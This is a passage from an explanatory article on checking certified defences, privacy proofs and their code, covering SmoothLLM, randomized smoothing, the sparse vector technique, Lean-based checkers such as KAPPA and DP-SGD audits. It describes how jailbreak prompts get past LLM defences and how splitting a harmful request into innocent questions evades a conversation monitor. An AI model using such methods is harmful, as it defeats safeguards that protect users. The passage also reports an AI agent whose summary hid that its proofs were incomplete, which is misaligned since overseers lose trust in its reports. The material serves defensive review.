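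The estimate can be wrong even if nobody adapts, because ε is defined for a single suffix but the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose that 19 out of 20 suffixes always fail after six changes and the twentieth always survives. The average survival rate is 5%, so the formula still gives 99.998%. But the defence stops only about 95% of these attacks, because the twentieth suffix works on nearly every copy and a vote cannot help. A reviewer could ask for each suffix's survival rate, which the same experiment would provide.

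### "Overly conservative"

Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe the original assumption as "overly conservative". In security, a conservative assumption overestimates the attacker, so any error leaves the real system safer than guaranteed. One part of the k-unstable assumption is conservative in this sense, because it treats every attack with fewer than k changed characters as a success, even though a single change sometimes makes a suffix fail.

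The other part of the assumption, that k or more changes always stop the attack, underestimates the attacker, and the experiments contradict it. In the case study, the original assumption puts the chance that the defence fails at about 1 in 44 million. If the attack still succeeds on 5% of copies with k or more changes, that chance rises to about 1 in 48,000. The original certificate therefore understated the chance of failure by a factor of roughly 900, and readers who hear that its assumption was conservative will wrongly trust it more.

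SmoothLLM can still be a useful defence. In the original experiments, it cut the success rate of GCG to below 1% on both models and halved that of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, although PAIR does not use the kind of suffix that the theorem covers. These measurements would be just as useful without the certificate.

### Assumptions that only limit the scope

Some assumptions limit what the attacker may do without predicting how attacks behave. Erase-and-Check, another defence for language models, deletes the last few tokens (the words or word fragments that the model reads) of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on what is left after each deletion. If the attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, and the defence deletes up to d tokens, one of the remainders is exactly the original request. The defence therefore catches harmful requests at least as often as the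 filter would without the suffix. This holds for every suffix within the limit, so nobody has to measure how fragile the suffixes are.

The attacker can still use prompts that the limit doesn't cover. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources and tried them on six open models behind several defences. The prompts use fluent language, such as a role-play or a fictional scene, and the harmful request runs through the whole text, so there is no suffix to delete. Deleting more tokens did not change how often these prompts succeeded.

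They report that SmoothLLM's character changes raised the attack success rate. Some of that rise may come from the scoring. Robey and colleagues had seen more apparent jailbreaks when they changed many characters, and found that some judges count a confused reply about "unrelated words and symbols" as harmful. Either way, the certificate does not cover these prompts. The attackers did not know which defence they faced, so getting around the assumptions took no special effort.

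Pratap and colleagues also built a conversation monitor on a classical theorem about detecting a change as quickly as possible. The theorem is correct, but it requires the monitor's score to drift upwards once an attack begins. An attacker can prevent the drift by splitting a harmful request into questions that each look innocent, and the monitor missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks.

A limit on scope is acceptable if the paper states it wherever it states the guarantee. If a paper proves that its method "detects harmful requests with up to 20 added tokens at the end", it can fairly claim that, but the same proof does not support calling the method a "certified defence against jailbreaks".

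### Recovering an image and classifying it

A theorem can have reasonable assumptions and a correct proof and still prove less than the paper promises. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) aims to protect image classifiers from an attacker who can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. It relies on the fact that a small number of frequency patterns captures most of a natural image, which is also why JPEG compression works. The algorithm alternates between estimating the k strongest patterns and estimating which t pixels the attacker changed. The theorem bounds the distance between the recovered patterns and the true ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the neural network will then classify the recovered image correctly.

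The theorem does not cover that last step. Bafna and colleagues wrote that getting close to the original image "should intuitively improve network accuracy", and they tested this by experiment. But adversarial examples exist because a very small change to an image can change the network's answer. To guarantee the label, they would have had to prove that the network gives the same label to every image within the recovery error of the original, which is the robustness problem they had set out to solve. They acknowledged that some adversarial examples might remain within that distance, but doubted that an attacker could find them, because they believed the defence had no usable gradient.

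The proof also relies on a condition that fails at the sizes used in the experiments. It requires the correlation between any combination of 3k frequency patterns and a few isolated pixels to be no more than about 0.19. The experiments used images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and k was 40. With the best choice of 120 patterns out of 784, the correlation with a single bright pixel is at least the square root of 120/784, or 0.39, so the condition fails for even one changed pixel. The theorem gives its limit on t only up to an unspecified constant, so a reader cannot see this without working through the proof. Reviewers should ask for the value of such a bound at the sizes used in the experiments.

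The attacks in the experiments targeted the network alone, without the recovery step. One attack reduced accuracy on pictures of clothing from 87.8% to zero, and the recovery step brought it back to 85.7%. On handwritten digits, accuracy went from 99.0% to zero and back to 72.8%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports an attack on the network and the recovery step together. The recovery step was fully differentiable, so a standard attack worked without further changes. It had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a network with no defence.

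*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also describes a warning sign that a reviewer could spot without running an attack. The original paper reported more than 75% accuracy on digits with 55 changed pixels, but earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. A defence can't be expected to recover the original label once the image shows a different digit.

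### A theorem that matches its claim

Randomized smoothing shows what a well-fitted theorem looks like. The method takes any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of an input, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing that label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the top label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, the label stays the same for every change shorter than

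$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. With only two labels, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The spam filter from the first section can be used to check this. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both a and b gives the example email scores with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The filter then marks 97.7% of the noisy copies as spam. On the standard bell curve, 97.7% of the area lies to the left of 2, so R = 2, the same limit that geometry gave.

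The proof works by finding the worst classifier that fits the measured probabilities. A change of length d shifts every noisy copy by d/σ standard deviations. The shift lowers the top label's share most when the boundary between the labels is flat and the input moves straight towards it. In the two-label case, that share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. The share stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

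The three questions have good answers here. The assumption concerns random noise and the conclusion concerns the worst possible change, so the assumption does not restate the conclusion. The theorem assumes nothing about how the underlying network behaves. It requires only p_A and p_B, which the defender can estimate by running noisy copies of the input through the network. In SmoothLLM, by contrast, k describes a string that the attacker has not yet written. An attacker who alters an image before it arrives can change p_A, but the defender then measures the new value, and the resulting certificate holds for the altered image.

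The claim in the abstract also fits the theorem. Cohen and colleagues report 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of length less than 0.5. Certified accuracy counts an image only if its label is correct and certified for changes of that size. The figure comes from 500 test images, so its margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

The method has limited accuracy. The classifier that certifies 49% of images at radius 0.5 gets 67% right without an attack. At radius 3, certified accuracy falls to 12%, and accuracy without an attack falls to 44%. The guarantee is also limited by how the theorem measures distance, which is the straight-line length of the change across all pixel values. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one brightness step out of 255 is nearly invisible, but it has a length of 1.52, well outside a radius of 0.5.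 Rotating an image slightly can move it much further.

Certification is also slow and carries a small risk of error. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method without this randomness, argues that even this risk rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that reducing it would take many more copies. The claim about needing many more copies seems overstated. If all 100,000 copies agree, smoothing certifies a radius of about 3.81σ at a 0.1% risk. Cutting the risk to one in a million with the same number of copies lowers the radius only to 3.64σ.

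An attacker can also try to make the system abstain, which it does when the vote is too close. A change slightly shorter than R can bring the vote close to a tie without reversing it. Finally, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describe how rounding can undermine certificates in practice, and the first offers a repair that has almost no downside for images.

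### Valid certificates on altered images

Users can still read too much into a correct certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that a smoothed classifier gave them both a wrong label and a certificate. Ordinary attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label, which leaves the image too close to a boundary to have a large radius. Ghiasi and colleagues allowed large changes but kept them smooth and close to grey, so they resembled soft shadows. They then adjusted each image until the classifier gave hundreds of noisy copies the same wrong label.

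On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On ImageNet, the altered images had smaller average radii than the natural ones: 0.38 compared with 0.61 at σ = 0.5, and 0.64 compared with 1.04 at σ = 1. These results don't support Ghiasi and colleagues' statement that the altered images had larger radii on average across the models and noise levels they tried. The attack still gets certificates for wrong labels, but on ImageNet those certificates are often weaker than the ones for natural images.

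Ghiasi and colleagues point out that every one of these certificates is valid. The original image has a different label, so it must lie outside the certified radius. The attack therefore falls outside the guarantee and cannot refute it, but it does refute the belief that a large radius makes a label more likely to be correct.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Position* with a useless classifier that gives every input the same label, which always gets 75% of the noisy votes. With two labels and σ = 0.5, it would certify every image at a radius of 0.34. They argue that the language of guarantees encourages people to treat certificates as a security measure and may lead them to skip other protections. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to look for adversarial examples.

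In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues obtained certificates for wrong labels with much smaller and less visible changes than the earlier attack needed. They changed only the regions of a photograph that matter most to the classifier and followed the natural outlines of objects. This worked even against a defence that cleans the noisy copies with a diffusion model before classifying them. They too state that the certificates remain valid.

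A certificate on an incoming image is still useful if something limits how much the attacker can change the image. Suppose the certificate has radius 0.5 and the attacker's change must be smaller than that. The original image then lies within the radius, so the model would have given it the same label and the attack failed. Nothing sets such a limit when a system accepts photographs that anyone can edit and upload, so a paper that recommends certificates for a real system should explain what keeps the attacker's changes below the radius.

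## Checking the proof by hand and by machine

A theorem can rest on reasonable assumptions, match its claim and still have a wrong proof. The sparse vector technique shows how easily this happens in privacy research. The algorithm takes about ten lines and its proof about a page, yet researchers published proofs for at least four versions that were less private than claimed.

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of 1,000 diagnoses affect at least 50 of its patients. The simplest private method adds noise to every count, but the privacy costs add up. To keep epsilon at 1 overall, each count can use only 0.001, so the typical noise is around 1,000 patients and the counts become useless. The sparse vector technique reports only whether each count is above or below the threshold, and it pays only for the "above" answers. If one person can change each count by at most 1, it works like this:

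1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold, once, and keep the result secret.
2. For each query, add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4c/ε to the true answer. Report "above" if the noisy answer reaches the noisy threshold, and "below" otherwise.
3. Stop after c "above" answers.

With epsilon at 1 and c at 5, the noise on each count has a scale of 20, no matter how many diagnoses the hospital checks. Laplace noise of scale b is a random number, positive or negative, whose average size is b. The proof uses only one property of this noise, which is that shifting it by d changes the probability of any given value by a factor of at most e^(d/b).

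### Why "below" answers are free

The proof pairs each run on one dataset with a run on its neighbour that gives the same output. *LightDP* (Zhang and Kifer, 2016) illustrates the pairing with a threshold of 4 and c = 1. The true answers are 2, 3 and 5 on one dataset and 3, 3 and 4 on the other.

| | Noisy threshold | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4, below | 3 + 0 = 3, below | 5 + 0 = 5, above |
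| Neighbour | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5, below | 3 + 0 = 3, below | 4 + 2 = 6, above |

The neighbour's run needs 1 more unit of noise on the threshold, which changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). It also needs 2 more units on query 3, one to match the higher threshold and one to offset the lower true answer. The query noise has a scale of 4/ε, so this changes the probability by at most another factor of e^(ε/2). The two factors multiply to e^ε, the limit in the definition of differential privacy.

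Queries 1 and 2 keep the same noise. Their answers can be at most 1 higher on the neighbouring dataset, and the threshold has already risen by 1, so they stay below it. For the same reason, a million more "below" answers would use none of the privacy budget. Each "above" answer uses some of it, which is why the algorithm has to stop after c of them and why the noise grows with c.

### Try the smallest case

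In *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, Lyu, Su and Li (2016) compared six versions of the algorithm. One was their own. The others came from a set of lecture notes, a textbook, and three research papers that used the technique to find frequent combinations of items, choose features for a classifier and generate synthetic data.

| Version | Noise on each query | Stops after c "above" answers | Epsilon it satisfies |
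|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, 2016 | Grows with c | Yes | ε, as claimed |
| Textbook, 2014 | Grows with c | Yes | ε, as claimed |
| Lecture notes, 2011 | Grows with c, but half as large | Yes | No finite value |
| Frequent items, 2014 | Does not grow with c | Yes | (1 + 6c)ε/4 |
| Feature selection, 2014 | None | No | No finite value |
| Synthetic data, 2015 | Does not grow with c | No | No finite value |

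Only two of the six have the claimed privacy, and only one of the five that came before their own.

Two queries about a single patient are enough to refute the feature-selection version. Suppose the patient has either disease A or disease B, and the first query counts patients with A while the second counts patients with B. The answers are (1, 0) if the patient has A and (0, 1) if the patient has B. Let the threshold be 0, and let z be the threshold after noise is added.

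If the patient has B, the output is "below, above" whenever z is greater than 0 and at most 1. With epsilon at 1, this happens about 20% of the time. If the patient has A, the same output would need z to be both greater than 1 and at most 0, which is impossible. Differential privacy requires the 20% to be no more than e^ε times zero, so no finite epsilon satisfies it. Anyone who sees "below, above" knows that the patient has B. The correct algorithm, with epsilon and c both at 1, gives this output 25% of the time for B and 17% of the time for A. The ratio is 1.5, which is under the limit of 2.7.

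Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, had published this counterexample a year earlier, and the algorithm it refutes was partly their own. They also built an attack that compares every pair of counts in a table and uses the answers to sort the counts by size. On four real datasets, with a claimed epsilon of 0.1, it recovered at least 96% of the counts between 0 and 5 exactly. This result is hard to judge because they don't report the score for always guessing the most common count.

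The faulty proofs bounded the probability of all the "below" answers, bounded the probability of all the "above" answers, and multiplied the two. In effect they assumed that

$$\int p(z)\,f(z)\,g(z)\,dz = \int p(z)\,f(z)\,dz \int p(z)\,g(z)\,dz ,$$

where p(z) is the probability density of the noisy threshold, and f(z) and g(z) are the probabilities of the "below" and "above" answers once z is fixed. This would be true if the two groups of answers were independent, but they share a threshold. In the example, multiplying gives 0.35 for B and 0.15 for A. The ratio is 2.3, so by this calculation the algorithm looks private.

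The pairing argument shows what went wrong. Raising the threshold handles the "below" answers and lowering it handles the "above" answers, but a single run can't do both.

If two queries don't break a claim, a reviewer can try more. The synthetic-data version adds noise to each query but never stops answering. Lyu and colleagues consider 2m queries whose answers are all 0 on one dataset, while on the neighbour they are 1 for the first half and −1 for the second. They show that m "below" answers followed by m "above" answers are at least e^(mε/2) times as likely on the first dataset, so six queries (m = 3) already exceed the claimed limit. A reviewer can also see informally that something must be wrong. If extra queries use no privacy budget, an attacker can repeat each one many times and take a majority vote, which averages out the noise and leaves the version with no noise.

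### Follow each constant

Every constant in a privacy proof should have a reason. In the noise scale 4c/ε, the c is there because up to c answers can be "above". One factor of 2 covers the rise in the threshold plus the fall in the query's answer, and the other is there because the queries get only half of ε.

The frequent-items version leaves out the factor c. The threshold contributes ε/4 to the privacy loss, and the noise on each query is so small that every "above" answer adds 1.5ε. The total is ε/4 + 1.5cε, the value in the table. The paper applied this version to counts that all move in the same direction when a record is added, which halves the amount each "above" answer adds. Even so, with c between 50 and 400, the proved epsilon is 38 to 300 times the claimed one.

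The error in the lecture notes is harder to see. For each query above the threshold, the algorithm publishes the noisy answer. The noisy threshold can't be higher than that number, so publishing the answer leaks information about the threshold, and the "below" answers then add to the privacy loss. The error enters the proof where it drops the condition that the published answer had to exceed the threshold.

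Constants can also be larger than necessary. The textbook version draws a new threshold after each "above" answer, so it needs c times as much noise on the threshold. Lyu and colleagues found that privacy doesn't require redrawing it. On one real dataset, with epsilon at 0.1 and c at 50, the items the textbook version picked were on average only about 30% as frequent as the true top 50, compared with more than 95% for their own version.

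A proof can go wrong by treating a quantity as constant when it isn't. For the versions with noisy queries, Chen and Machanavajjhala argued that one dataset makes a certain output at least κ^t/2 times as likely as its neighbour does, where t is the number of copies of each query and κ is greater than 1. They concluded that the ratio grows without limit as t increases. But κ is a minimum over an interval that widens with t, so κ itself can fall towards 1. If κ stays at 1.1, κ^t grows without limit, but if κ is 1 + 1/t, κ^t never exceeds 2.72.

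Lyu and colleagues noticed the mistake only when they saw that the same argument would "prove" the correct algorithm isn't private. The conclusion about the noisy version was right, and they proved it a different way. A reviewer who can't find the flaw in an argument can test it the same way, by applying it to a case where the answer is already known.

### Where "approximately" becomes "at most"

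A heuristic argument that two quantities are about equal doesn't establish which is larger, as a guarantee requires. Wherever a proof uses an approximation, the reviewer should write in the inequality the theorem needs and check that it holds.

A step written as an approximation often holds as the inequality the theorem needs. In one step, Chen and Machanavajjhala have n queries that each go right with probability 1 − β/n, and they write that all of them go right with probability (1 − β/n)^n ≈ 1 − β. The theorem needs this probability to be at least 1 − β, and it is. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the exact value is 0.904 and 1 − β is 0.9.

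*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a proof with an inequality in the wrong direction. Arab, Lando and Oliveira (2025) set out to prove that, for certain heavy-tailed distributions, a weighted average of independent draws tends to be larger than a single draw. One step drops a term to get a lower bound on a probability. The term is never positive, so dropping it can only raise the expression, and the result isn't a valid lower bound. Setting x = 0 exposes the mistake, because the bound then requires a probability of at least 2. The theorem is true, and Arab, Lando and Oliveira published a corrected proof in 2026.

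### Early tools for privacy proofs

Zhang and Kifer designed LightDP, a small programming language that checks the pairing argument. The programmer states how far each piece of noise must shift on the neighbouring dataset. For the sparse vector technique, the shift is 1 for the threshold, 2 for an "above" query and 0 for a "below" query. The software confirms that both runs give the same output and works out an expression for the total privacy loss, which a standard program verifier can then bound.

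The sparse vector technique needed just two lines of annotation. Most earlier tools added to the privacy loss on every pass through the loop, so they couldn't prove any finite epsilon for an unlimited number of queries. LightDP could also search for the pairing with the smallest privacy loss. Shifting the threshold by 2 and the "above" queries by 3 also gives a valid proof, but only of a weaker bound, 7ε/4.

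StatDP, which Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, looks for counterexamples. It starts with pairs of short lists of answers that could come from neighbouring datasets, such as (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 2, 2), and runs the algorithm many times on each list. It picks the output that looks most suspicious, then uses fresh runs to test whether that output is more than e^ε times as likely for one list as for the other. It needs fresh runs because the most suspicious of many outputs will often look bad by chance. StatDP found counterexamples to faulty versions of the sparse vector technique and other algorithms within seconds.

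Like any test, StatDP can miss very rare violations, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Both tools were also built for short algorithms, but many theorems that reviewers see are about training procedures or need pages of probability theory.

### KAPPA

A proof assistant such as Lean can check any of this mathematics, but someone has to translate the paper first, which can take an expert weeks. KAPPA, which She and Wang released in October 2026, uses language model agents to do the translation. One agent writes each theorem in Lean and lists the steps of the printed proof. Another compares the Lean statement with the paper before anyone tries to prove it, and the software records a fingerprint of the statement so that any later change is detectable. A third agent then fills in the proof.

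A machine-checked proof has to follow the paper's own argument. A different proof of the same theorem would show that the theorem is true, but not that the paper's argument is valid. In one demonstration, a short note claims that x² ≥ x for every real number x because x and x − 1 always have the same sign. The proving agent stops at that step, a second agent refutes the statement in Lean with x = 1/2, and a third confirms that the refuted statement is the one in the note.

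Every numbered result gets one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Verified unconditionally | Lean accepts the paper's proof of the whole statement | That the Lean statement matches the printed one |
| Verified conditionally | Lean accepts the proof, given a list of inputs such as a cited theorem or a fact the paper asserts without proof | The statement and every input on the list |
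| Issue recorded | The printed statement or its proof has a fault, and a second agent has confirmed it | The step that fails and the evidence |
| Unfinished | KAPPA reached no conclusion, for example because Lean's library lacks a concept | The whole proof |

She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published statistics papers whose authors later corrected them. The agents saw only the uncorrected versions and had no network access. A search of 443 transcripts found no sign that the agents had looked at the corrections.

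KAPPA found the published error in all three papers. In the paper on comparing forecasts, a quantity that measures evidence should have an expected value of at most 1, and KAPPA built a counterexample from a single coin toss in which the expected value is 5/4. In the paper on heavy-tailed distributions, it found the reversed inequality and suggested a shorter repair than the authors'. In the paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples, it worked out that one condition fails when a parameter lies between 2 and about 2.58, the same range as in the authors' correction.

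It also reported nine problems that aren't in the corrections. She and Wang checked them by hand and agreed that all nine were real. Most were missing conditions for extreme cases, but two theorems were false as printed.

They then gave the same papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger of the two models that KAPPA uses, once as an agent that could run Lean and once as a chat without tools.

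| Results out of 23 | KAPPA | Agent with Lean | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Proved or refuted in Lean as printed, with no conditions | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Rests on a hidden assumption or a narrower statement, or has no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

All three approaches found every published error, so a reviewer who only wants to know whether something is badly wrong could start with a chat. KAPPA's main advantage is the evidence it provides. The agent with Lean reported proving two theorems about forecasts, but its files covered only some of the cases, and its summary didn't mention this. But the agent also proved several cited results that KAPPA had left as conditions. Claude agents graded the answers under rules fixed in advance, and She and Wang checked the grades.

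The first check of each paper took two to three hours and cost $36 to $65. Rechecking the corrected versions cost $15 to $31. Many authors could afford to run these checks before submitting, whether or not venues require formal proofs.

The test can't show how often KAPPA would miss an error in an ordinary submission. She and Wang knew what had been corrected in the papers when they chose them, and they favoured proofs that Lean's library could mostly express. For the Monte Carlo paper, they checked only the results around the known error. Two of the corrections appeared before the models' training cutoff, so they may have been in the training data. The correction to the Monte Carlo paper came after the cutoff, so that case is better evidence that KAPPA can find an error without having been trained on the correction. The tests cover 42 results, including those in some short practice papers,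 and She and Wang say this is too few to estimate error rates.

A reviewer should also trust KAPPA's files more than its prose. In the 14 reports that She and Wang list, a fact-checking agent found 9 to 25 problems in each first draft. The problems included suggested corrections that no reviewing agent had made.

### Asking the author

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a similar tool for authors checking their own papers. When a sentence has more than one reasonable meaning, the software prompts the author to choose the right one. The author also handles any repair that would substantially change a main result.

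The software's developers tried it on one of their own papers, about the effects of treatments during extreme events. Five of the seven results did not hold as printed. Three of the five depended on a faulty formula for the treatment effect, and their proofs also had other errors. In a counterexample the software constructed, the formula gives 3/2, but the true effect is 3/4. The developers accepted weaker statements, and Lean then verified all seven results.

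The run also listed 94 places where the software had to choose a reading of the text, such as whether a condition holds for both treatments or just one. Most readers would probably have made the same choices. But if a single paper leaves that many choices open, a reviewer who formalizes someone else's theorem will have to guess at some of them or, preferably, ask the authors.

Their paper on optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, did much better, and Lean verified all twelve results as printed. In a paper on neural causal models, Lean verified 20 of 29 results and refuted two minor ones that could not be repaired.

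### A correct proof of a different statement

The proof assistant Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the formal statement means the same as the printed one. One of She and Wang's practice papers claims that there is a constant C such that p(1 − p)/n ≤ C/n for every n. If the formal version puts "for every n" before "there is a constant C", then C can depend on n, and Lean will accept a proof that shows almost nothing.

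In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) built a library of learning theory in Lean by supervising an AI agent for about 500 hours. The agent produced roughly 30,000 lines, and three false statements survived several rounds of its own review. One assumed that the number of small balls needed to cover a set can't grow too much when their radius halves, which didn't follow from the stated conditions. In another, at least one of two conclusions was supposed to hold, but both fail for some parameter values. The last used a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve, although the curve could rise above the rectangle.

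Lean never accepted proofs of these statements, although Zhang and colleagues describe the danger as a successful proof of a false statement. The agent kept failing and restructured the proof more and more drastically. A person eventually found counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues now advise people to review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and to recheck a statement when its proof stays stuck.

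A false formal statement gives some warning because nobody can prove it, but a true statement that is weaker than the paper's claim can be proved without revealing the problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for both kinds of error in collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical certificate that the problem was defective.

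These numbers are not an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions, one problem can raise several findings, and most findings are only warnings. Half of the certified findings are the same kind of fault in one collection, which had stated facts as axioms. Lean treats an axiom as already proved, so a prover can "solve" such a problem by citing the axiom.

The warnings still show what can go wrong. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for non-negative whole numbers, and it also defines division by zero as 0. With n records, a bound of 1/(n − 5) on a privacy leak could therefore come out as zero when n is 5 or less. Assumptions can also contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. One problem required a sequence to have no period smaller than N, but the formal definition counted zero as a period of every sequence. No sequence could satisfy the assumptions, so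 a prover could finish the problem without doing any of the mathematics.

Even experts can misjudge which differences from the textbook matter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, for example, wrongly say that the formal version of an algebra exercise omits a necessary condition, that a space be finite-dimensional. The exercise requires only that every subspace have a complement, which follows from the standard axioms that Lean includes. The formal version is therefore true and more general than the printed one.

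Language models can help compare the two versions, but they may raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better.

### What the reviewer still has to read

A reviewer with a machine-checked proof can skip most of the proof, but not the formal theorem or the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter. It helps to start by finding one concrete case that satisfies all the assumptions. In another of She and Wang's practice papers, the agents stated a theorem for every process with certain properties. If no such process existed, the theorem would be true but useless, so KAPPA asked a person to rule this out.

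The reviewer should also read the list of axioms, which Lean can print for any theorem, and ask about any beyond the three standard ones. Recompiling the proof with a current version of Lean is also worthwhile. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that could make a failed proof look successful, and that at least three published AI proofs depended on it. KAPPA's tests used an affected version, 4.19.0, but its audit would probably catch such a proof because it checks that each theorem exists and lists its axioms.

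In a privacy theorem, the definition of neighbouring datasets needs the most careful reading. Some papers call two datasets neighbours if one has an extra person. Simple counts can then only move in the same direction, and Lyu and colleagues prove that the sparse vector technique needs only half as much noise on each query. Other papers let one person's record change, as in the example with diseases A and B. One count can then rise while another falls, and with half the noise the same kind of proof gives a guarantee of only 1.5ε instead of ε. Lean would accept a proof of ε under the first definition, and someone reading a paper that uses the second would have no reason to suspect a problem.

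## Checking that the code matches the theorem

Even a proof that Lean has checked applies to the algorithm printed in the paper, not the program that handles people's data. The clearest examples come from private training of neural networks, because auditors can measure how much the finished models leak.

Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (here, the change to the model that would reduce its error on that example fastest), and moves the model by the average. DP-SGD first clips each example's gradient, shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. It then adds random noise to the total, in proportion to C. Privacy depends on how large the noise is compared with the sensitivity, which is the most that one example can move the total.

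If the code underestimates the sensitivity, it adds too little noise. Nothing crashes, and the model becomes more accurate, so the authors have little reason to look for a mistake.

### Auditing Backpropagation Clipping

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found this kind of bug in Backpropagation Clipping, a method that another group had released that year. The method clips two quantities used to compute the gradient, rather than the gradient itself. In each layer of the network, it limits the length of the layer's input to C₁ and the length of the error signal coming back through the layer to C₂, which keeps the length of the layer's gradient to at most C₁ × C₂. A model trained with the released code correctly classified 98.9% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, with a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of one in 100,000.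 Tramèr and colleagues put the improvement over the previous best at a factor of 30, which is large enough to warrant a reviewer's scrutiny.

An audit needs two datasets that differ in one record, and an attack that guesses which of them a model was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues used the 60,000 MNIST training images as one dataset and added one image to make the other. They gave this image a wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in one corner to make it stand out. The attack guesses that the model was trained on the image if the model's loss on it is below 2.64.

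They trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. The attack flagged 4,922 of the models that had seen the image (true positives) and 174 of those that had not (false positives). Under differential privacy, the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε at 0.21 and 174 false positives, that allows about 216 true positives, far fewer than the 4,922 observed.

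To allow for chance, Tramèr and colleagues used Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals, a standard method for proportions, and made them wide enough that the chance of error was below one in ten billion. At that level the true positive rate is at least 4,491 in 100,000 and the false positive rate at most 274 in 100,000, so

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{0.04491 - 0.00001}{0.00274} \;\approx\; 2.796 .$$

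Under the claimed epsilon, an attacker's odds could change by a factor of at most 1.23, but the audit shows that the true factor is at least 16. Tramèr and colleagues chose the image and the threshold of 2.64 in earlier runs, then used fresh runs for the test, as StatDP does.

### One division too many

The code mishandled the batch size, which was 4,096. It averaged the loss over the batch, as most training code does, which divides each example's error signal by 4,096. It then clipped the signal to C₂. But when it calculated the sensitivity, it divided C₁ × C₂ by 4,096 again, as though the clipping had come first.

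With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.01, the program set its noise for a sensitivity of about 0.0000024, but the clipping only guaranteed a sensitivity of at most 0.01. The real influence of one image was between these two values. In the last layer, the error signal for the usual classification loss has a length of at most √2, or 0.00035 after the division, so clipping at 0.01 had no effect there. One image could still move that layer's gradient by about 140 times as much as the noise was meant to hide.

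Tramèr and colleagues suggest a check that takes one line of code. If one example can move the batch gradient g by at most s, a batch of |B| examples can't produce a gradient longer than |B| times s:

$$\lVert g\rVert \le |B|\cdot s .$$

Here the limit is 4,096 × 0.01/4,096 = 0.01, and the gradients in the original code exceeded it. The check can miss a bug because gradients from different examples point in different directions and partly cancel. A more sensitive version is to compute the gradient of the same batch with and without one example and compare the difference with s.

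The method's developers accepted the finding and set out to add the missing noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier private training projects with very similar mistakes. They recommend writing out the algorithm for individual examples wherever the code clips them, because an algorithm written for whole batches hides the step where this error occurs.

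### What an audit costs and what a pass means

Tramèr and colleagues trained 200,000 models, which made their graph convincing, but they estimate that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claimed epsilon of 0.21 with 99% confidence. Training 1,000 models would take about 8 hours on one GPU. The estimate looks right. If the 1,000 models were split evenly between the two datasets, the measured rates would give about 25 true positives and one false positive, which puts epsilon above roughly 0.6.

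But the estimate leaves out the search for a good image. Tramèr and colleagues trained 26,000 models to test 25 candidates and another 2,000 to set the threshold. That adds between 45 and 230 GPU hours, depending on which of the paper's two figures for training speed is right. A reviewer can skip the search and pick one strange-looking image, but might miss a real violation.

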